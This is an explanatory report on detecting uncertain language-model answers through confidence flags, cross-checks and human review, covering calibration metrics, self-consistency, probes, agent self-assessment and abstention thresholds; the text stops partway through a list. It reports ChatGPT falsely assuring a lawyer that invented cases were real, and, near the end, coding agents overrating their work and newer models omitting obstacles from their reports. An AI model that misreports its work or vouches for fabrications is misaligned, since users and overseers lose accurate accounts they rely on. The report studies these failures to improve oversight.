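# Flagging uncertain AI answers and checking them with other models and with people

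## The problem and the measures used to study it

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions by writing one word or word-fragment at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones, so readers often can't tell them apart by the wording. People now rely on these systems for legal research, medical questions and programming, where a wrong answer that looks right can do harm before anyone notices. System designers therefore add checks meant to catch these errors early.

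### A wrong answer that looked right

In September 2025 the California Court of Appeal decided *Noland v. Land of the Free*, an employment dispute. The plaintiff had lost on summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial. Part of her appeal depended on whether the defendants could file the same motion again after a judge had denied it for lack of proper notice. Her lawyer's brief cited *Schimmel v. Levin*, with page numbers, for a quotation that settled the point in her favour: the bar on repeat motions applied even when the first had failed on procedural grounds.

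An AI tool made up a quotation attributed to *Schimmel v. Levin*. The case is real, but it never mentions summary judgment, and the judges knew of no case that contained the quoted words. *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025), a reading list for lawyers, reprints the opinion, in which the court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated.

The lawyer had tried to check the brief. According to Mixon (2025), in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, he wrote a draft, had ChatGPT improve it, and then ran the result through Claude, Gemini and Grok to look for errors. He did not read the final version before filing it. The fabrications reached the judges even though four AI systems had handled the brief. Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, thinks the citations were correctly formatted and the checking systems had no way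 to detect that they were false. His explanation is plausible, but no experiment supports it. The case is one of many. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve material fabricated by AI.

The invented *Schimmel* passage is an example of a confident error, a wrong answer to which the model attaches high confidence. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) want to reserve the word "hallucination" for such errors, where false information comes without a suitable warning. They regard a wrong answer with an honest hedge as only a hypothesis, which the reader can check. The distinction matters here because a checking system can use hedges to identify answers that need checking, and confident errors come without them.

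### Three ways of catching errors

Designers respond to the problem in three main ways.

- **Flag or withhold.** The system uses some signal of the model's own doubt to mark an answer as unreliable, or to hold it back altogether. Any such signal about whether the model's answer is right is a self-assessment.
- **Cross-check.** The system puts the answer to one or more other models. They may answer the same question afresh, so that the system can compare results, or one of them may act as a verifier, which reads the first model's answer and judges it.
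- **Send to a person.** The system passes doubtful cases to a human reviewer. This is one form of escalation, which also covers passing a case to a stronger model.

Each can fail. *Noland* shows a failed cross-check, and an earlier New York case shows the other two failures. In 2023 a lawyer named Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had given him were real. Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* recounts that ChatGPT wrongly told him they were and that he could find them in reputable legal databases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel records that Schwartz searched for the full text of one decision, failed to find it, and still relied on it before the court. "I just never thought it could be made up," Schwartz testified. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking.

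### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

To say how well any of these checks works, one needs measures, and the measures start from confidence: a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, attached to an answer and read as the chance that the answer is correct. A system can ask the model to state the number in words, or compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text. (Whether such numbers deserve belief is an empirical matter, and the next section takes it up.)

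Calibration and discrimination are two properties of confidence that are easily confused. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that calibration is a property of a whole batch of answers, and that a model can be calibrated while nobody knows which answers in the batch are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

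Three hypothetical models each answer the same ten questions, getting nine right and one wrong. They have the same accuracy and differ only in the confidence they attach to their answers.

| Model | Confidence on the nine right answers | Confidence on the wrong answer | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all nine | 90% | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% on all nine | 40% | 0.40 | 1.00 |
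| C | 90% on seven, 60% on two | 80% | 0.23 | 0.78 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated because it gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its confidence is useless for finding the error, though, since the wrong answer has the same confidence as the right ones. Model B is badly calibrated because the answers it gives 60% confidence are always right. Yet setting aside its answers below 50% catches the error without losing any right answers. Model C's confidence helps somewhat in finding errors, but one error has higher confidence than two of the right answers.

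The last two columns put figures on this. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures miscalibration. To compute it, sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, ignoring the sign. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of all the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

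For model C, the 90% bin contains seven answers, all correct, for a gap of 0.10. The 60% bin contains two, both correct, for a gap of 0.40. The 80% bin contains only the one wrong answer, for a gap of 0.80. The sum of the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers, is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.23, where a perfect score is 0.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If a researcher put all ten of C's answers into one wide bin, the average confidence would be 83% against an accuracy of 90%, and the ECE would drop to 0.07, because overconfidence in some answers cancels underconfidence in others. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers in each, while other papers divide the confidence scale into equal widths, so small differences in ECE between two papers may mean little. A low ECE is also easy to get. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized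 Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can reach zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as model A does.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right answer and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A coin flip would score 0.5, and a score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. With nine right answers and one wrong one, there are nine possible pairs. Model C's confidence is higher for the right answer in seven pairs and lower in two, so its AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Model B's is higher for the right answer in all nine, which gives 1.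 Model A's is the same for both answers in every pair, which gives 0.5.

Some studies report a third figure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Models A, B and C score 0.09, 0.16 and 0.10. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and in this example Model A scores best even though it is the only model whose confidence does not distinguish the wrong answer from the right ones.

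Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, which measures discrimination, harder to interpret and less useful in deployment because it ignores whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. Yona and colleagues recommend putting discrimination first, since a system can only remove errors that it can tell apart from right answers, and their argument is the stronger one for catching errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense motivate calibration with an example of two models that are both right 90% of the time, one of which has its errors flagged. This example illustrates good discrimination, and model A would satisfy their definition of calibration while flagging nothing.

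The two faults also differ in how easily an engineer can repair them. With a batch of answers already marked right or wrong, the engineer can learn that B's 60% means "almost always right" and its 40% means "almost always wrong", and relabel the numbers. Relabelling that preserves their order doesn't change AUROC. Relabelling can't fix A, because its numbers don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration matters when somebody has to act on a single number, such as a doctor deciding whether 85% is good enough, or a designer choosing a cut-off before seeing any results. Some signals, such as a verifier's bare "accept" or "reject", are not probabilities, so calibration doesn't apply to them, but one can still measure how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

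### Coverage and selective risk

A working system must use the signal to decide whether to answer or hold back, and two further measures describe the result. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers rather than withholding an answer or escalating. Selective risk is the error rate among the questions it answers. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, in which nobody downstream has a reason to look again because the system has accepted the answer.

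The rest of this report uses one running example. A model judges 1,000 claims, such as that a certain quotation appears in a certain case, and answers yes or no to each. It gets 900 right and 100 wrong. A flag marks 200 of the answers as doubtful, and 60 of those are wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Flagged | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| All claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

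Coverage is 800/1,000, or 80%. Selective risk is 40/800, or 5%, half the model's original error rate of 10%. The 40 remaining errors are confident errors, meaning wrong answers that were not flagged.

A flag that marked 200 answers at random would catch about 20 errors and leave about 80 among the other 800, so the risk would stay at 10% rather than fall to 5%. Model A's kind of confidence could not be expected to do better than this random flag. A perfect flag of the same size would catch all 100 errors and bring the risk to zero. As a ranking signal, the flag in the example has an AUROC of about 0.72. It also held back 140 right answers, more than two for every error it caught.

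Selective risk means little without coverage, since a system can reach a very low risk by answering almost nothing. Suppose the designer flags 400 answers instead of 200, and 80 of the 400 are errors. Coverage drops to 60% and selective risk to 20/600, or 3.3%. The first 200 flags removed 60 errors and the next 200 removed only 20, because the system flagged the clearest cases first. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible cut-off gives the risk–coverage curve, which *SelectiveNet* (2019) treats as the system's full performance profile. A designer can use the curve to find the lowest risk at a chosen coverage or the highest coverage at a tolerable risk.

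Selective risk also depends on how accurate the model is without the flag. A better model that got 50 of the 1,000 claims wrong would have the same 5% risk at full coverage, with no flag. To judge the flag itself, researchers have to compare the selective risk with the same model's error rate when it answers everything.

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) argue that a system which is right 90% of the time but cannot identify its errors is far less useful than one which answers 60% of questions with near-certainty and abstains on the rest. On the 1,000 claims, the first system would leave 100 unmarked errors, and the second would leave 400 claims for somebody else to settle. They are right when errors have serious consequences and a reviewer is available, but this is much less clear when nobody is available to review the 400 claims.

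### Sorting answers and correcting them

The check described so far only sorts answers into those to trust and those to doubt, but other checks change the answers. Suppose a second pass over the 1,000 claims reverses 60 of the model's verdicts, of which 45 were wrong and 15 were right. Because the claims are yes/no, the reversals correct 45 errors and introduce 15, so the total falls from 100 to 70. Coverage is still 100% and the error rate is now 7%, but the 70 remaining errors are unmarked. The flag left only 40 unmarked errors, but it also left 200 claims unanswered.

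A check can be good at identifying which verdicts are likely to be wrong without being good at correcting them. The flag in the example is useful for sorting, since 30% of the verdicts it marks are wrong, against 5% of the rest. But reversing all 200 flagged verdicts would fix 60 errors and create 140, raising the total from 100 to 180.

The same procedure can also be used for both correction and sorting, so it is easy to treat evidence for one use as evidence for the other by mistake. A common method is to ask a model the same question many times and return the most frequent answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, separates the claim that this majority voting makes answers more accurate (correction) from the claim that the degree of agreement shows which answers to trust (sorting). Voting can improve accuracy even where agreement is a weak guide to which answers to trust.

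In Sedoc and colleagues' system, one model defends an answer in a series of small claims, a verifier challenges the weakest of them, and the first model may change its answer during this process. The system reports an answer as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the first model never changed it. It excludes revised answers even if they are correct, because the need to revise is a sign of doubt.

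## What a model's confidence in its own answer measures

The flag in the running example must be based on some signal. A designer can get a model's self-assessment in at least six ways, which differ in cost and in how much access to the model they require. A customer of a commercial chatbot sees only its text. Some companies also let programmers see the probabilities the model assigned to the words in that text. Reading a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to each word, requires a copy of the model.

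| Signal | How to compute it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is, in words or as a number | Text |
| Token probability | Read the probability the model gave its answer while writing it | Probabilities |
| P(True) | Show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "True" | Probabilities |
| Self-consistency | Ask the same question many times and take the share of the most common answer | Text, many runs |
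| Semantic entropy | Ask many times, group the replies by meaning, and measure the spread | Text, many runs, and a way to compare meanings |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on the model's activations, using answers already marked right or wrong | Activations |

### How the signals work

Stated confidence is the easiest kind to get. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed each model a question and the answer it had given, then had it pick one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. Other researchers ask for a number from 0 to 100. The model generates these ratings like any other text, so they need not match a probability inside the model.

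Token probabilities come from the writing process. At each step the model gives every possible token (a word or word fragment) a raw score, converts the scores to probabilities, and picks the next token from them. On a four-option question, researchers read off the probabilities of the four option numbers. The conversion is

probability of option i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ sum over options j of exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

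where z is a raw score and T is a constant called the temperature. Take scores of 8, 4, 2 and 0. With T = 1 the top option gets 98%, and with T = 4.1 it gets 57%. Kumaran and colleagues chose T on 1,000 practice questions so that the probabilities matched accuracy as closely as possible. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they needed 4.1, which means its raw probabilities were far too high.

These probabilities work better for multiple choice than for free text. "The Court of Appeal decided it" and "It was a Court of Appeal decision" mean the same thing, but the model divides its probability between them. A low probability for either sentence may therefore reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about which court decided the case.

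P(True) avoids the wording problem by turning any answer into a yes/no question about that answer. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, along with P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) credit that work with showing that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly.

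Self-consistency and semantic entropy both use repeated replies to one question, as majority voting does. The replies differ because the model's choice of words is partly random. Self-consistency is the share of replies that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes in the whole spread. In its simplest version, the program groups replies that mean the same thing, often with the help of another language model, and computes

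H = −(sum over groups of p × ln p)

where p is the share of replies in the group. Suppose a program asks a model ten times which court decided a certain case. Seven replies, in various wordings, mean the California Court of Appeal, two mean the California Supreme Court and one means a federal court. The entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten replies with ten different meanings would give 2.30. A 7/3 split would give 0.61 and a 7/1/1/1 split 0.94, although self-consistency is 70% for both, as it is for 7/2/1.

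### Why repeated sampling misses confident errors

Now suppose a federal court decided the case and all ten replies name the California Court of Appeal. The replies form one group, with p = 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0, and self-consistency is 100%. Ten identical right answers would get the same scores.

Drawing more samples can show how likely the model is to give an answer, but it adds no information about whether the answer is true, because every sample comes from the same probabilities. If the model gives a wrong answer a 98% probability, ten samples will all repeat it about 82% of the time, and a thousand samples would only estimate the 98% more precisely.

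Ding measured how often models consistently give the same wrong answer. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models each question 50 times, collecting 265,000 samples in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, and from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. For each batch of 50 samples, Ding compared the share that gave the majority answer with whether that answer was right.

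GPT-4.1, the top model in the family, reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA batches. Keeping only the answers from those batches would discard the other 23% and lower the error rate from 52% to 48%. The same cut-off worked better on GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, where it kept 62% of the answers and lowered the error rate from 48% to 36%. When the mini model reasoned step by step first, the cut-off lowered its error rate from 42% to 28%.

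Ding suggests that the cause is post-training, the stage in which a company tunes a model towards responses that people prefer. Post-training can concentrate the model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, and scoring that rewards guessing may have the same effect. The audit did not test this explanation, but Ding also ran a side experiment with 48 questions in which the order of the options was shuffled. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy dropped from 50% to 29%, and the model chose option D only about 16% of the time, regardless of its text. The sample is small, but some of the agreement on GPQA seems to come from a preference for certain letters rather than knowledge of science.

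The 48% could be too high for current systems. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and much stronger models have replaced it. Some GPQA questions also appear to have ambiguous or wrong answer keys, which inflates the error count. Ding ran a small check on newer models from Anthropic, with 48 GPQA questions and ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong, compared with 42% overall. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, only 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 37% overall. A designer would have to measure how useful self-agreement is for each new model, and can't assume it is more useful in more expensive ones.

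A model can give the same correct answer every time it is asked a question, yet change that answer when given misleading context. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context to the questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In their example, the model reliably named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after seeing several supposed peers agree on Palis. Thirty identical answers to a question asked on its own are therefore weak evidence of what the model will answer in the middle of a long document or conversation.

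### Stated confidence and token probabilities compared

Kumaran and colleagues collected stated confidence and token probabilities for the same answers, so the two can be compared. They turned SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, into a four-option multiple-choice test and asked each of four models 1,000 questions.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, token probabilities, raw | Calibration error, token probabilities, corrected | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probabilities |
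|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Stated confidence has a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for adjusted token probabilities. This comparison favors the probabilities because the researchers adjusted them on practice questions but left the stated confidence raw. Before the adjustment, the probabilities had a larger error than stated confidence in three of the four models. Relabelling the stated confidence values on the same practice questions reduced their error to about 0.03 or less.

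The difference in discrimination is more serious because relabelling can't remove it. With an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, stated confidence was not much better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the running example of 1,000 claims, the flag marks 200 answers and catches 60 errors, which leaves a selective risk of 5%. Its AUROC is 0.72, within the range that token probabilities reached. A flag that marked the same number of answers with an AUROC of 0.55 would catch 29 errors, only nine more than a random flag, and leave a selective risk of 8.9%.

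The study mainly tested whether models act on their confidence. When GPT-4o had to choose one of four options, it got 637 of the 1,000 questions right and 363 wrong. The researchers then added a fifth option for declining to answer and advised the model to be cautious. It declined 566 questions, got 300 right and got 134 wrong. The token-based confidence from the first round was by far the best predictor of which questions it declined, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty. The model acted on its confidence but gained little accuracy by doing so. The error rate among answered questions fell from 36.3% to 30.9%, and the model gave 229 fewer wrong answers and 337 fewer right ones.

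To test whether confidence affects the decision to abstain, the researchers used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on new questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence made the model decline 66.5% of the questions, and the strongest steering towards high confidence made it decline 7.0%. Confidence therefore does drive the decision to abstain, at least in this model. Between those two settings, coverage (the share of questions answered) nearly tripled, while accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Steering towards low confidence therefore made the model almost as likely to withhold a right answer as a wrong one.

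In the last round, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but they did not apply it literally. When GPT-4o's corrected confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only about 46%.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

In all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after accounting for token probabilities. Because stated confidence is so poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, this suggests that it partly measures something other than correctness.

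Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, followed this up with eight models, including four reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without any hint that it might later withdraw the answer. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and either showed it to a user or replaced it with "I don't know". Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the ratings ranked right answers above wrong ones, and how well the same ratings ranked kept answers above withdrawn ones. The ratings predicted the model's decision better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. The average difference was close to zero when token probabilities were used instead of ratings.

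Such a gap could arise even if the rating were purely an estimate of correctness. If the model kept every answer it rated above 70, the rating would predict that decision perfectly, but it would predict correctness imperfectly, because some answers rated 90 are wrong.

Kumaran tested this by removing from each rating the part that token probabilities could predict, assuming that those probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about the answer. If the ratings were just noisy estimates of correctness, only noise should have remained. In the four models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

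Kumaran trained two probes on activations recorded just after Gemma 4 31B had given its answer, before it had any prompt about withdrawing it. The probe for whether the answer was correct reached an AUROC of 0.66, while the probe for whether the model would later withdraw the answer reached 0.94. At that point, the activations hold much more information about whether the model will keep its answer than about whether the answer is right.

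This is good evidence that stated confidence contains something besides an estimate of correctness, at least in the models without written reasoning. The test is less conclusive for reasoning models because their doubt is spread over pages of working, which makes the probability of the final answer token a poor measure of their evidence. In those models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. It may be the best signal available for them, especially as many companies don't expose their token probabilities. The ratings also carry some information about correctness. Across all eight models, their AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. But a rating of "95% sure" depends more on whether the model would stand by its answer than on whether the answer is correct, so a designer who reads it as a 95% chance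 of being right is misreading it.

### What probes pick up

A probe doesn't avoid this difficulty, even though it bypasses whatever the model writes about itself. An engineer trains the probe to tell answers already marked right from those marked wrong, using the activations alone. But the model's own assessment of its answer is usually correct, so with ordinary examples nobody can tell whether the probe has learned to detect correctness or that assessment.

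Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used cases in which a model's judgement of its answer conflicts with whether the answer is correct. Four open models answered each question eight times, on mathematics and on film actors. Lu kept the questions that had produced both right and wrong answers, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. The answers were then divided into four groups by whether they were correct and whether the model said they were.

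| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

Group C contains the confident errors. In Lu's example, a model answers 197 when asked for 14 × 14 (the correct answer is 196), then gives an 86% probability that its answer is correct.

A simple probe takes the average activation of group A and subtracts the average activation of group D. New answers score high if their activations point in the direction of that difference. Lu showed that the difference is the sum of two parts, one associated with correctness and one with the model's judgement. The two parts work together on ordinary cases but against each other on the conflict cases, where correctness should put B above C and the model's judgement should put C above B. In Lu's simplified account, if the correctness part has length a and the judgement part has length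 b, the average score of group C exceeds that of group B by b² − a², so C ranks higher on average when the judgement part is longer.

The judgement part was usually longer than the correctness part. Beyond the models' early layers, the probe mostly ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu also built a probe from the correctness marks alone, and it made the same mistake in all eight tests where Lu trained it on one subject and tried it on the other. The judgement part carried over between mathematics and films in every model, while the correctness part did not.

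The models in these tests had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which is small by current standards. Lu also selected questions on which the models' answers varied and their judgements were firm, so the results don't show how common groups B and C are in normal use. A probe may well perform respectably on average, because groups A and D are the usual cases. It is weak on group C, the errors that a checking system most needs help with.

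### The case for using self-assessment

The signals in these experiments were weak but still informative. Kumaran's models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones in all 24 combinations of model and question set, by 3 to 26 percentage points. In Ding's audit, agreement rose with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Models can therefore partly predict which questions they will get right, so the early result of Kadavath and colleagues has held up in a limited form. The newer studies used questions hard enough to produce many errors, and the signals may do better on easier ones.

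A weak signal is most useful where acting on it wrongly does little harm. Ding simulated a system that stops sampling as soon as the replies so far agree. It needed 60% fewer samples than the full 50 and made no more errors. Here self-agreement only determines how many samples to draw, so it does not have to show that the answer is true. Accepting an answer without review because the samples agree requires agreement to be a far more reliable sign of correctness.

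Combining signals has brought limited gains. On 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1-mini, Ding averaged the rankings from self-consistency, stated confidence and P(True). This reduced the calibration error to 0.13, from 0.30 or more for each signal alone, but the correlation with correctness was 0.30, no better than the 0.31 for self-consistency alone. A possible reason is that a second signal adds little to the first. In the models Kumaran tested without written reasoning, stated confidence added a median of only 2% of what the signals together could explain about correctness, beyond what token probabilities already explained.

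All of these question-answering results come from models older or smaller than the best of late 2026. Reports on newer models often measure something else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, has a section on hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. A hallucination rate can show that a model makes fewer mistakes, but a measure of discrimination is needed to show whether the model's confidence would single out the mistakes that remain.

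### Agents that overrate their own work

More recent evidence comes from agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands to repair a program. An agent's confidence is about whether it has finished the task or will succeed, and no single token's probability represents that, so the usual method is to ask the agent.

Kaddour and colleagues tested three leading models of early 2026 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, software problems whose solutions usually change several files. After an agent wrote a patch, a new agent running on the same model read the task and the patch and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. In another condition, the estimating agent saw only the task and the original code, before any work began.

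| Model | Tasks solved | Average predicted success after the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC before the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models predicted at least twice as many successes as they achieved. Their estimates also barely separated good patches from bad ones, which is the harder fault to fix. Surprisingly, agents that had not seen the patch did slightly better in every case. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that a sensible-looking patch may draw the reviewer's attention away from how difficult the task is.

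Estimates made during the work were no more helpful. The confidence of GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually fell as the work went on, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. A system that called for help whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted both kinds of task alike.

The researchers got better-calibrated estimates when they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs. One task required a small correction to Open Library, an online book catalogue. An ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that later code would leave out the new field and gave the patch 25%, and the patch did fail. Across all tasks, the new instruction cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

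Part of this gain came only from the models giving lower estimates overall. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failing ones, so it became less overconfident without getting better at telling the two apart. Relabelling its original estimates would have been enough to give a calibration error of 0.01. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failing patches than for working ones, by 16 points against 8 for Claude Opus 4.5, but these differences too could be due to chance.

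The reviewers in this experiment could read the code but not run it. A coding agent in ordinary use can often run tests, and a failed test is better evidence than an opinion about a patch. The figures therefore measure judgement by reading alone, as in any task that has no tests to run.

Household robots have to judge their progress from what they see. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) had eight widely used models control an agent in simulated homes and report on their own progress before, during and after each task. The simulator recorded the true state of every object, so the researchers could mark each report right or wrong. They also introduced faults that produced no error message, such as an action failing or an object moving after the agent had put it in place.

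The models' forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate as a task went on, but their estimates of what they had achieved so far became less accurate, with more overestimation in the later stages. They often reported progress when nothing had changed and failed to report when a finished step was undone. For example, an agent that has to put a key on a table should report a setback if it drops the key on the way. The models were overconfident in every kind of judgement, though their confidence still separated right reports from wrong ones to some extent. Yang and colleagues see this as a reason to use such reports to choose which steps to verify, not as grounds for trusting the agent.

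An agent's report can also mislead by omission. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. The increase appeared in two tests. On most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as the old one. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions under "Blocker Deception". Better calibration would not necessarily fix the problem, because a model may detect that a file is missing and still not mention it. A system that reads only the final report would then count the task as finished. OpenAI has added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

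## Flagging or withholding answers below a confidence threshold

A system needs a rule for acting on a confidence score. The simplest rule is to show answers above a threshold unchanged and flag or withhold the rest. Engineers call this the reject option, and it is much older than language models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits Chow (1970) with showing that answering only above a threshold is an optimal policy. The result assumes that the confidence score equals the answer's true chance of being right.

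### Hedges, flags and silence

A system can hedge an uncertain answer, flag it or withhold it. A hedged answer expresses doubt in its wording, as in "It was probably the California Court of Appeal". A flagged answer keeps its wording, and the system adds a visible mark such as "low confidence". If the system withholds the answer, the reader sees only "I don't know" or a notice that the case has been sent elsewhere.

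In the running example, withholding the 200 flagged answers leaves the reader with 40 errors. If the system marks those answers instead of withholding them, the reader gets all 100 errors, and the benefit depends on whether people heed the mark. Hedges such as "probably" are the hardest to control, because the model determines when they appear and they have no fixed meaning.

The distinction also changes what researchers measure. Moon used a language model to classify whether each reply amounted to declining to answer, and a simple program to search the first sentence for an abstention phrase. For one model, the first method counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the second counted 1%.

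### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer costs k and silence scores 0. If an answer has a chance q of being right, giving it scores on average

q × 1 − (1 − q) × k = q(1 + k) − k

This is above zero when q > k/(1 + k). With a penalty of k = 3 for a wrong answer, the threshold is 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

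In the running example, 70% of the 200 flagged answers are right, so 140 are right and 60 are wrong. With k = 3, giving them would score 140 − 180 = −40, so the system should withhold them. With k = 1, giving them would score 140 − 60 = +80, so the system should give them. Whether to withhold flagged answers therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which can be greater for a law firm than for a trivia game.

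If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −k and withholding an answer scores s, then answering has the higher expected score when the model's confidence is above (k + s)/(1 + k). When a person has to review the withheld answers, the time this takes makes s negative, which lowers the threshold. With k = 3, the threshold is 75% when s is 0 and 70% when s is −0.2.

The threshold is the minimum confidence for each accepted answer, so the accepted answers as a group should be right more often than the threshold requires. With a 75% threshold, if half of the accepted answers have a 95% chance of being right and half have an 80% chance, the selective risk is 12.5%, although the threshold allows up to 25%. This assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated. If answers that it rates at 80% are right only 60% of the time, the same threshold lets through answers that lose points on average.

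### The argument that grading rewards guessing

Language models seldom decline to answer of their own accord. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation based on how developers grade them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Their argument has five steps:

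1. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text, produces models that make plausible errors.
2. Most influential benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.
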